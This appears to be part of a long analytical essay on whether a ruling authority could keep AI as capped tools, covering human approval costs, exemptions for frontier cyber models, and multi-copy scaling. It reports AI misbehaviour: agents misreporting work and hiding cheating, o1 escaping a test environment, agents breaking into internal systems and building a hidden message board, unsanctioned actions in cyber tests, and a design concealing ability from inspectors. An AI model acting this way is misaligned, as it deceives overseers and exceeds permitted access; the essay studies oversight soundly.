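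The safety paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and leaves experimental tests to future work. LawZero's research page describes one experiment on existing models. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. This may help show whether a model can detect that it is being trained, but it is not evidence that a Predictor would be accurate or free of goals.

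Bengio told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers"*, that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals because AI was advancing faster than he had expected. It now wants to demonstrate a way to train AI without almost systematically producing models that cheat and hide it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, and Scientist AI's first job will be to block harmful actions by systems such as Claude and Gemini. Scientist AI would therefore start by supervising agents rather than replacing them.

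### Barak's thin layer

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gives a different reason to think that agents need little ability of their own. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he argues that large static models could do most of the intellectual work, while the agents that use them add little. The title compares these models to a forklift, which supplies the strength to move a crate but does not choose where it goes.

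On this view, a short script could run the tuberculosis programme. It would get each experiment from a large model, send the instructions to a laboratory and store the result. The script could do very little without the model, which would not change as the work went on. A human could approve each request, or a central AI could check the requests and cut off the script's access if one looked suspicious.

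This suggests that a ruler should guard the models more closely than the agents. But a thin layer of code is also easy to write, so a thief who copied the model could soon have a capable agent. The large models are also no longer only predictors. Bengio describes how companies now use reinforcement learning to train them to act in the outside world with software tools. The code around the model may still be thin, but much of the skill at pursuing a goal is now inside the model.

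### Long tasks and speed

Critics of tools also doubt that a chain of small jobs can replace one agent that follows a project from beginning to end, since mistakes add up. If a programme has 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of going right, the whole programme has a 37% chance. Defenders of tools can answer that short jobs are easier to check. If a separate checker catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the programme's chance rises to about 90%.

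A test at Carnegie Mellon University suggests that such checks would be valuable. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that nine AI systems had worked on 15 open research problems with powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition that the scientists had set, and about 114 failed on scientific integrity, most often because they described work that the system had not done. Some gave figures that contradicted the system's logs. A narrow checking service could catch those errors by comparing the figures with the logs. It would have more trouble with the 21 cases in which a system reduced the scope of the problem without saying so, because a checker would need to understand what the original question was for. One of the nine systems, GPT-6 Astra, also judged the papers, but human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only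 about two-thirds of the time. The test did not include a team of tools under human direction, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

Human approval slows research proportionally more when each experiment is short. Suppose the tuberculosis programme needs 200 rounds, each with a two-day laboratory test. A day of human review after each test would lengthen the programme from 400 days to 600, which a ministry without competitors could probably accept. But if each test were a one-minute computer simulation, the same reviews would turn a job of less than four hours into one of about 200 days. The delay would therefore be worst in fields such as software and AI research, where many experiments need no laboratory. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents partly because of such delays.

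The usual reply is to automate the approvals by having a program apply rules that people wrote in advance, as in Bengio's Scaffold. That would remove most of the delay, but the Predictor and the program would then choose and carry out actions together, which makes the combination an agent. The authority could read the program, which makes the final choice, but it would still have to trust the Predictor's estimates, because the program would act on them before any human had looked at them.

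## The view that agents displace tools and limits give way

Critics of tool AI expect people to drop it once agents are available. The independent researcher Gwern's main reasons are that agents work faster, because they don't wait for a human to approve each step, and become more intelligent, because choosing their own actions helps them learn. If so, an authority that allows only tools loses speed and quality, and the loss grows as AI improves.

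### What a human approver costs

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most a whole process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, even a program that took no time at all could only double the firm's trading speed.

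In general, if humans do a fraction *h* of the work at their old pace and AI does the rest *s* times faster,

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

Suppose a ministry's project takes 100 units of time. AI does 90 units of the work 100 times faster, and humans do the other 10 at their usual speed. The 90 units shrink to 0.9, so the project takes 10.9 units, a speed-up of about 9 times. Infinitely fast AI would only raise the speed-up to 10 times.

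The humans in this example work as fast as before, but their share of the project's time has risen from 10% to 92%. Replacing them at the start would have saved at most 10% of the time, but replacing them now with AI that is also 100 times faster would cut the project from 10.9 units to 1. Gwern therefore expects the gain from removing the human to rise as AI improves, until the replacement is worthwhile even if the AI is worse in other respects.

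Human approvers can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a program's help. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from its suggestions, and from about 2007 the humans' own mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games. But a chess player soon finds out whether overruling the program was right, and the program never tries to take the player's place. A ruler keeps human approval partly as a defence against betrayal, and a long run of approvals that turned out to be unnecessary doesn't show that the defence is useless.

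Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses Amdahl's law to ask how much human effort remains as agents improve. Liang divides a task into *E* decisions. For a fraction ν of them, the agent cannot predict what the human wants, so the human has to specify it. The human also checks the output, corrects errors and breaks the task into pieces, at a cost per decision of *a*, *b* and *c*:

human effort = (ν + *a* + *b* + *c*) × *E*.

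Better agents reduce the numbers in the bracket, but a task twice as large still needs twice the human effort unless all four reach zero. In one of Liang's simulations, with 30% of decisions novel, a much better agent that caught most of its own errors cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36. Liang presents the simulations as illustrations of the assumptions, not proof of them, and considers the assumption that the agent learns nothing during the task the most likely to fail.

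Liang also assumes that the goals come from the human, and leaves out agents that pursue their own goals. The assumption matters a great deal to a ruler. Some of the 10 slow units in the ministry's project might consist of checking arithmetic, which a machine could take over with little danger. Others might consist of deciding what the project is for, and a delegate could speed those up only by guessing what the ruler wants or by deciding in the ruler's place.

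### How approval wears out

Human control can also weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's programming agent, whose users approve each action by default. People who had used it fewer than 50 times turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. From October 2025 to January 2026, the length that only one in a thousand uninterrupted runs exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

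These users still supervised the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they had largely replaced approving actions in advance with intervening when something looked wrong. That is reasonable in programming, where people can usually undo a mistake, but it would be a poor defence against a coup. Anthropic also found in its wider data that people supervised harder work less. Humans had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

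Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. A reviewer who approves one request after another stops paying close attention and, because they no longer do the underlying work, gradually loses the skill to judge it. If developers treat the approvals as a sign of good performance and train on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. They base their claims about lost attention and skill on decades of automation research, but describe this training effect only as a possibility.

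Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotating staff between tasks, and having experts regularly do the work without AI. These remedies take time and money, so an authority without competitors could keep them up more easily than a company could. But it would have to notice the problem first, which is hard because a reviewer who approves everything leaves much the same record as one who has found nothing wrong.

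### Learning by choosing

A patient ruler might not mind slow work, but Gwern also argues that agents do better work than tools, because a system that can choose what to look at, which data to collect and what to try next will learn more than one that has to use the data it is given.

Suppose the tuberculosis researchers want to find the lowest dose of a drug that kills the bacterium, and know only that it lies between 0 and 1,024 milligrams. Testing every whole number of milligrams would take about a thousand tests. A system that chooses each test based on the last result could start at 512, go to 256 if that dose works or 768 if it doesn't, and keep halving the range. It would find the answer to within a milligram in ten tests. Gwern cites theoretical results in which choosing examples this way reduces the number needed from roughly 1/ε to the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable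 error.

For some skills, a fixed dataset may contain nothing useful to learn from. Gwern imagines training a robot arm on random movements. Gripping an object takes a long sequence of precise movements, so the data would probably include no successful grips. An agent can instead try its best guess, see how close it came, and try again. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that had never come up in human games.

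Defenders of tools can accept these examples, because choosing a test is different from being able to run it. A tool could recommend each of the ten doses while a chemist ran the tests, and the researchers would still save 99% of the work. AlphaGo acted only on a simulated board. Gwern counts many such things as actions, including which part of an image a network focuses on and how quickly it adjusts during training. An authority could allow all of these and still keep its AI systems away from laboratories, weapons and money. It would have more trouble with skills that a system can learn only through millions of attempts in the outside world, since nobody could approve each attempt.

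Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can answer questions and take no other action. Where acting helps, it can do better than the tool, and where acting doesn't help, it can do the same. In symbols, if *V* is how well a system performs,

best *V* among agents ≥ best *V* among tools,

because the set of agents includes every tool. Gwern states two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn where acting is unhelpful and stop, and it must be working over a long enough period for its experiments to pay off. He also grants that someone could accept the proof and believe that the two are equally intelligent, since the sign allows equality.

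The proof also assumes that *V* measures what the user wants and that the user gets the best agent. Training might instead produce an agent that could behave like a tool but doesn't. A ruler who fears betrayal is worried about this outcome, so the proof gives that ruler no reason to switch from tools to agents.

Experiments on language models partly support the argument about learning. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of improving a model after its main training. Offline training trains the model directly on a fixed set of examples of better and worse answers. Online training first uses the examples to train a scoring model, then has the original model write its own answers and learn from their scores. The scoring model contains no information beyond what is in the examples, and Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions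 both methods lead to the same result, but in practice online training usually works better.

Swamy and colleagues found most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A simple judge is easier to learn from limited data, and it then narrows the search for a good model. If they are right, learning from its own attempts should help a model less with work that is as hard to check as to do. Such work may include much of the long-range planning a ruler would want from a very capable subordinate.

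Gwern expects the advantage of agents to grow as computers and data sets get bigger and tasks get harder. *Aletheia* (2026) found the opposite trend with size when it trained models to judge computer code. Online training beat offline training by 23.27 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but by only 6.65 points for one with 14 billion, so the gap shrank but never closed. The study covers only small models and one kind of task, so it doesn't settle what happens at the frontier, but it's a reason to doubt that tools must fall further behind.

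Training might also turn a tool into an agent unintentionally. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test, and how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, cheated on programming problems and sometimes hid it. However, both models were already using software to carry out tasks, so their behaviour shows that agents can exceed their instructions, not that a pure predictor can become an agent.

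### A tool's best plan

Even a tool that never acts could recommend that its controller turn it into an agent. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, considers a tool asked to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its controller's resources. Those resources include energy, money, influence and the tool itself, which may be the most useful of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better the more intelligent the tool is.

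This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might involve copying the tool's software into another machine, or getting people to always consult the tool and follow its advice. *Tools versus agents* adds that people can stop a plan halfway if they dislike where it is going, which would make the plan ineffective. A tool that searches for effective plans will therefore favour those that nobody would want to stop, or at least not until it is too late.

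In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one reader objected that a tool told to do something limited and then stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that the tool could suggest a plan that makes it an agent and then stop as instructed. Another reader complained that the argument rests on vague hypotheticals. Armstrong claimed only that it certainly holds in a toy case, and said the real question was how far it generalises. The argument is much weaker for a tool like Google Maps, which can search only through routes, not through changes to itself.

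A cap on ability also weakens the argument, because a limited tool would make only a limited agent. But a capped adviser might make a similar recommendation. If the ruler asks how to cure a disease as fast as possible, the honest answer may be to build a more capable system and let it do the research. The adviser needs no hidden motive to say this, and the ruler can't dismiss it as a malfunction.

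No experiment has tested Armstrong's argument directly. The nearest evidence is in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), which tested 11 models by requesting advice about investments, studies, careers and new businesses. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of five recommendations, usually in first place. That might have been good advice. In a stricter test, Trabelsi and colleagues changed only a job's title, from an ordinary one to one related to AI, and the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%, although the actual difference between such jobs was under 3%. So an AI adviser may overrate AI in general, but the study did not test whether it would recommend more power for itself.

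### RAND's two economies

The economist Tobias Sytsma tried to estimate how much an economy would lose by keeping AI as a tool. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares a Tool World with an Agent World from 2025 to 2045. Both start with the same population, capital and technology, and in both

output = *K*<sup>0.35</sup> × (*A* × *L*)<sup>0.65</sup>,

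where *K* is capital, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is labour.

In Tool World, *L* counts only humans. AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, so *A* grows faster. In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce, and each does the work of 1 to 10 humans in production or 1 to 20 in research. Their number depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought, but at some point between 2026 and 2030 they become able to replicate themselves, and their number can then grow faster than the hardware.

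Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different ones. On average, Tool World grew by 2.0% a year and Agent World by 5.8%. The mean difference was 3.8 percentage points and the median was 2.6. By 2045 Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large.

A few explosive runs raise that last figure. A steady lead of 3.8 points a year would make an economy only about 2.1 times as large after twenty years, and the median lead would make it about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of runs Tool World grew faster, by around 0.1 points a year, because the agents were inefficient and hardware was scarce.

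The gain also depends heavily on how far agents take over research. In runs where agents made up less than a quarter of the researchers, Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World. In runs where they made up at least 90%, it was growing more than 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045. If this is right, an authority that lets a few agents into its laboratories would gain little, and would have to hand over nearly all its research to get the large gains.

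Sytsma assumes that alignment succeeds and the agents reliably do what people want, so the figures leave out the danger that makes a ruler want a limit. The model's assumptions also nearly guarantee that Tool World grows slowly, because its workforce can grow only as fast as the human population, by 0.5% to 0.7% a year. Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising for that reason.

Neither world includes capped delegates that an authority can copy. Tool World has no AI workers, while every agent in Agent World is at least as productive as a human and may be many times more so. In the formula, two workers who are each half as productive as a human add as much to *L* as one human does, which suggests that a cap would require extra hardware but would not stop growth. But the formula assumes that more workers can make up for lower ability, in research as well as in production, so the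 model can't show whether they do.

Sytsma also calculates that, through 2045, the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for its slower growth, depending on how much the planner dislikes risk. A ruler might have much more than that to lose. If an authority valued its own survival at 280 times 2025 output, an added 1% risk of overthrow would cancel even the higher estimate of the gain from faster growth.

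### The arguments without an outside rival

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern says that people will choose agents because users want them, those who do without them lose out in markets and wars, and tastes differ enough that somebody is bound to try them. A single ruling authority faces no foreign armies or companies and can forbid its subjects to experiment, so the only one of these reasons left is its own desire for what agents provide.

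Several of Gwern's examples would be much weaker under a single ruling authority. Delay cripples a trading firm only because another firm can trade sooner. Gwern expects the Pentagon to adopt fully autonomous drones to stay ahead of Russia and China, but those would no longer be separate powers.

Amdahl's law is arithmetic, so it still applies when no one else is racing to finish. The ministry's project will take 10.9 units of time with human approval and 1 without it. But the value of saving those 9.9 units depends on how patient the ruler is. Sytsma's model contains no rival economies either, so a singleton that kept limits would forgo the extra growth in the model. Citizens who want cures and higher incomes could press for agents for that reason alone.

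The argument from learning is harder for a patient ruler to dismiss. If a tool took ten times as long as an agent to reach the same answer, the ruler could wait, but a robot arm can't learn to grip from data that contain no grips, however long the ruler waits. Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on competition either, nor does the tendency of reviewers to tire and lose their skills. A singleton could slow that decline with more staff and shorter shifts, but the harm would also have far longer to build up.

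Most of these arguments count against a rule that AI may only advise, but they don't show that the agents that replace the tools must be highly capable. An authority could remove most of the delay by letting millions of modestly capable agents act without approval, while still refusing to build anything above its capability cap. It would then have to decide whether any of its work was both too hard for those agents and important enough to justify a stronger one.

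## The view that only a few functions should be exempt from the limit

A ruler who finds a few jobs that capped delegates can't do could exempt those jobs and keep the cap everywhere else. For example, a world authority might keep its AI tax inspectors and grid controllers well below the frontier, but let one highly capable system look for new medicines and another guard its computer networks. Supporters of this approach accept that the exempt systems would be dangerous, but hope to contain the danger by limiting their number and giving each a specific job.

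### Task-directed AGI

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on an early version of this idea. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) describes an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can reason about almost any subject) that carries out short-term goals its users have chosen. He contrasts it with a "sovereign", Bostrom's word for a system that makes its own long-term plans. A task-based system told to paint all cars pink should do so and stop, not go on to fill everything it can reach with pink cars.

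*Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains what makes a task safe to hand over. The system must be able to finish it in a limited region of space and time, with limited effort, and further effort must bring no added benefit. The system then needs only as much power as the task takes. Its designers also have less to explain, because telling it how to cure cancer without harming anyone would be hard but probably easier than describing everything that people value.

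Arbital emphasises one drawback, "ongoing moral hazard". People who can give orders to such a system may be tempted to misuse it for as long as they have it, whereas the builders of a sovereign are tempted mainly during development. A ruler who exempted a research system would therefore have to watch both the system and the minister who assigns its tasks.

In the discussion under the entry, one participant objected that people would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He suggested that the system could usually predict what its users would say and only occasionally ask them. The reply was that the system might then find a plan that people would mistakenly approve and that would kill them. An authority with only five exempt systems could involve people in many more of the decisions. But Yudkowsky was thinking about how to build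 the first very capable AI systems, and did not propose a cap on all the others.

### Who gets Anthropic's strongest models

AI companies already make exceptions of this kind for some users of their models. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to organisations that would use it for defence, and did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and reports that over 40 other organisations received access. They could search their own systems and open-source software for weaknesses.

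The group grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the new members on 2 June. They came from more than 15 countries, and many ran or supplied power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters against dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government then ordered the company to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so within three days of the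 release it had switched off both versions for all customers.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method revealed nothing special, since several weaker models could find the same flaws. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that the first group included more than 100 institutions. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones, when the controls ended.

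Since October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised practice attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
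| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 |

All three levels prohibit extortion, election interference and physical damage, among other things. The latest restricted model is also open to vetted life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

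Anthropic gives the public a frontier model for most subjects and withholds its full ability in a few. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many questions about cybersecurity and biology go to weaker models instead. A cautious ruler would do nearly the reverse, using weak delegates for most subjects and strong ones for a few. Both Anthropic and the ruler still have to decide who gets the exceptions and stop those people from using them for anything else.

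### Keeping a model inside the company

The narrowest exception would let only people inside the company use the strongest model directly. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Under one proposal, outsiders would benefit from the models only through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields.

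Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the company's own use of such models is a good reason to agree. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, all of which are useful for building the next model. An internal-only rule would protect the public from hackers who might misuse the model, but it would leave the model where it could do most to shape its successors.

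For a ruler, the equivalent would be a frontier system that works only for the central authority, while everyone else receives finished products. This would prevent ordinary ministries from misusing the system, but it would not protect the ruler from the system itself or from the people at the centre who run it.

### Four ways to bound an exception

Suppose the authority exempts one system from the limit so that it can repair the software of the world's power grids. The authority could restrict the system to that subject, set how long the exemption lasts, require several people to authorise the system's use, or reset it afterwards.

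A limit by subject would allow the system to work only on grid software. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so a system good enough to repair the grid would also be good at many other things. The authority could block other uses with classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers. These have trouble with borderline cases, because someone who wants to repair a flaw and someone who wants to exploit it both begin by looking for it. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that stopped the reported method in over 99% of cases but also interfered more often with ordinary programming. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such methods.

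The authority could instead restrict what leaves the system. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, but they cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and that a person must approve each repair. This is a strong safeguard against a customer who wants to build a weapon, but a weaker one against a disloyal system, which could hide a new flaw in a repair.

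A limit on duration works best when the job has an obvious end. An authority can withdraw a system once it has designed a vaccine, but the power grid will need protection for as long as it exists, and each time the exception is due to expire, ending it will look risky. In April Anthropic said that defending the world's infrastructure might take years. In October it moved the existing Glasswing members to the Specialized level of its standing programme. Also, if the system thinks a hundred times as fast as its supervisors, even a one-week limit gives it the equivalent of almost two years.

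Joint authorisation means no one person can use the system alone. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized access with the US government, and in-house teams at the Red Team level must confirm that someone with authority over the target has approved each test. But a second official adds little protection if both rely on the same misleading summary from the exempt system. Officials who wanted the same thing could also approve each other's requests. And if every approver has a veto, any one of them can leave the grid undefended during an attack by refusing.

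The last method is to reset the system after each task, as *AGI and Lock-in* proposes for AI researchers. A reset undoes changes to the system itself, but not to the software it wrote, and it does not erase any messages the system left for later copies to find. Such messages are plausible. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into internal systems during testing, and that researchers later discovered agents had built their own message board, though it does not suggest that the agents did either to survive a reset. After a reset, the system also has to learn the grid again before the next repair, so the authority would be tempted to let it keep notes.

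### Whether the exceptions give away too much

The main objection to this approach is that the jobs most likely to earn an exemption also confer power. An AI tax inspector with too much ability might steal some revenue, but a system that designs AI could influence the capability and goals of every later delegate. A system that guards the authority's networks has to be able to enter them, and if the army is automated, its weapons are on those networks.

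Suppose the cap is 60 on some scale of ability, and the authority exempts a research system that scores 90. It asks this system to make its ordinary delegates cheaper to run. The new design scores 60 on every test but can reach 80 when it tries, and the inspectors, who also score 60, don't notice. The authority meant to exempt one system but now has a million delegates that can exceed the cap. Bergemann and his co-authors' point about hidden ability applies more strongly here, because a very capable system would have hidden it.

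Tests of current models give some support to the worry about security work. Axios reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create false identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the activity came from Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own incidents involved models it was deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards. So some of the incidents occurred where a company had lifted its usual limits. But testers were looking for dangerous behaviour, and these incidents don't show how often the same models misbehave in ordinary work.

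Whoever grants the exemptions also gains power. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In a singleton, people would have reason to court, and perhaps to replace, the official who decided which ministries could have a frontier system.

Supporters of narrow exceptions reply that a few dangerous systems are much easier to watch than many. Suppose the authority has 10,000 inspectors. If all its million delegates are at the frontier, each inspector has to watch 100 of them. If only 20 are, and the others need little attention, each of the 20 can have 500 inspectors. The 20 may be just as likely to turn on the authority as a million copies of the same design, but they would have to defeat a large workforce that was not on their side. This is a good reply as long as the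 20 don't control that workforce or its weapons.

The view also assumes that exempting only a few functions would mean exempting only a few systems. Cyber defence is one function, but Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools for it. This is partly because it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. A singleton that prevented anyone else from having such models could manage with far fewer defenders. Limiting the number of exempt systems would be harder if its ministries each wanted their own frontier systems.

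Extra inspectors help little if none of them can follow what the system is doing. Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A ruler could respond by exempting only work whose results weaker systems can check. A repair to a power station's software might qualify if the authority can first try it on an isolated copy of the station. A new method of training AI would be much harder to check this way.

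## Whether numbers and time can replace a more capable subordinate

If an authority caps the capability of its AI delegates but can copy them freely, it can put a thousand of them on a task, or let a few work on it for years, instead of building one delegate above the cap. Whether this succeeds depends largely on how the separate efforts combine into a result.

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how members' contributions combine. In a disjunctive task, the group succeeds if any one member finds the answer, as when a hundred delegates search for a compound that kills a bacterium. In a conjunctive task, every part has to go right, as in launching a rocket. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates so that their errors can cancel out. In an additive task, such as checking tax returns, the contributions add up, so capping each subordinate's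 capability does little harm there.

### Many attempts at one answer

Suppose a capped delegate has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the authority can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 149 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 0.01% chance, it takes about 30,000 attempts to reach the same 95%. If the chance is zero, more attempts don't help.

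Time and numbers are interchangeable here. If an attempt takes a week, a single delegate would need almost three years for 149 attempts and about 575 years for 30,000, but enough copies working at once could finish either job in a week. The authority would still have to pay for the attempts. Suppose a frontier system would solve the problem on the first try, and each attempt by a capped delegate costs a thousandth as much. Then 149 attempts would cost about 15% as much as using the frontier system, and 30,000 would cost thirty times as much.

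The authority can't easily find out in advance how likely each attempt is to succeed. If the first 1,000 attempts all fail, it can be fairly confident that the chance per attempt is below 0.3%. To rule out a chance of 0.01% with the same confidence, it would need about 30,000 failures in a row, and by then it would have done the whole search.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether repeated attempts would help. A delegate that solves 2% of a set of problems might have a 2% chance of solving each one on any attempt, in which case 149 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. Or it might solve the same 2% every time and never the others, in which case repetition would not help.

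Small current models fall between these extremes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 openly available models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4% of the problems. If every problem had been equally hard for the models, 30 attempts would have solved practically all of them. On competition mathematics, the figure rose from 29.7% to 47.1%. Repetition therefore produced correct answers to a substantial number of additional problems, but all 30 copies failed on about half. Most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which lowers scores, so these results are better evidence of the value of repetition than of how good such models are at mathematics.

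### When nobody can recognise the right answer

A correct answer among thirty is useful only if the authority can identify it. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, and a laboratory can test whether a compound kills a bacterium. When no such test exists, the obvious substitute is a vote.

Suppose there are two possible answers and each delegate independently has a 60% chance of choosing the right one. A majority vote among three delegates is right about 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each delegate has only a 40% chance, a vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common. Adding more copies of a model makes the vote settle on whichever answer that model gives most often, even if it is wrong.

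In the experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič, voting captured almost none of the benefit of having more copies. Going from 2 copies to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the test. The two models that reason before answering regardless of instructions gained 7.2 and 2.8 points between 1 copy and 30, because their answers varied more. Frontier models usually reason first too, so voting may help them more than it helped most models in the study, though still not by much.

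Letting the copies read each other's answers and revise their own helped far more. Teams of five went from 34.1% to 61.9% on the school mathematics problems after two rounds of revision. But team size hardly mattered, since the gain was 26.5 points for a copy with one teammate and 26.6 points for a copy with 29. This suggests the copies benefited from a second attempt rather than from each other's ideas.

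Bertalanič and Fortuna had tested this explanation a few months earlier in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Before revising their answers, some copies of a model read other copies' answers, some saw only their own earlier answer, and some saw answers to unrelated questions. On one set of arithmetic word problems, the model was at first right about 10% of the time. Reading other copies' answers raised its accuracy by 16.4 points, and rereading its own answer raised it by 18.2. Answers to unrelated questions had much the same effect as the model's own. An authority that wants better arithmetic from a capped delegate should therefore give it more time before giving it colleagues.

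Bertalanič and Fortuna also calculated how many independent opinions a team really contains. If the answers of any two members have a correlation of ρ, a team of *N* is worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent members. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, 30 members are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no team is ever worth more than 2. When copies of a 7-billion-parameter model debated, the limit was about 1.2 on two multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on the arithmetic. For a larger model from the same family it was lower still, between 1.0 and 1.3. This isn't necessarily a failing, because copies that all give the right answer also count as one opinion. But it does mean that extra copies of a good model add very little that the first one didn't supply.

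Mixing models from three developers raised the limits to between about 1.8 and 2.9, though a ruler would then have to vet three designs for loyalty.

### Averaging estimates

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton found that the median guess of a crowd at a fair was within 0.8% of the true weight of an ox. Individual guesses were widely scattered, but people's errors were different enough to cancel out. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same error. For *N* copies with independent random errors,

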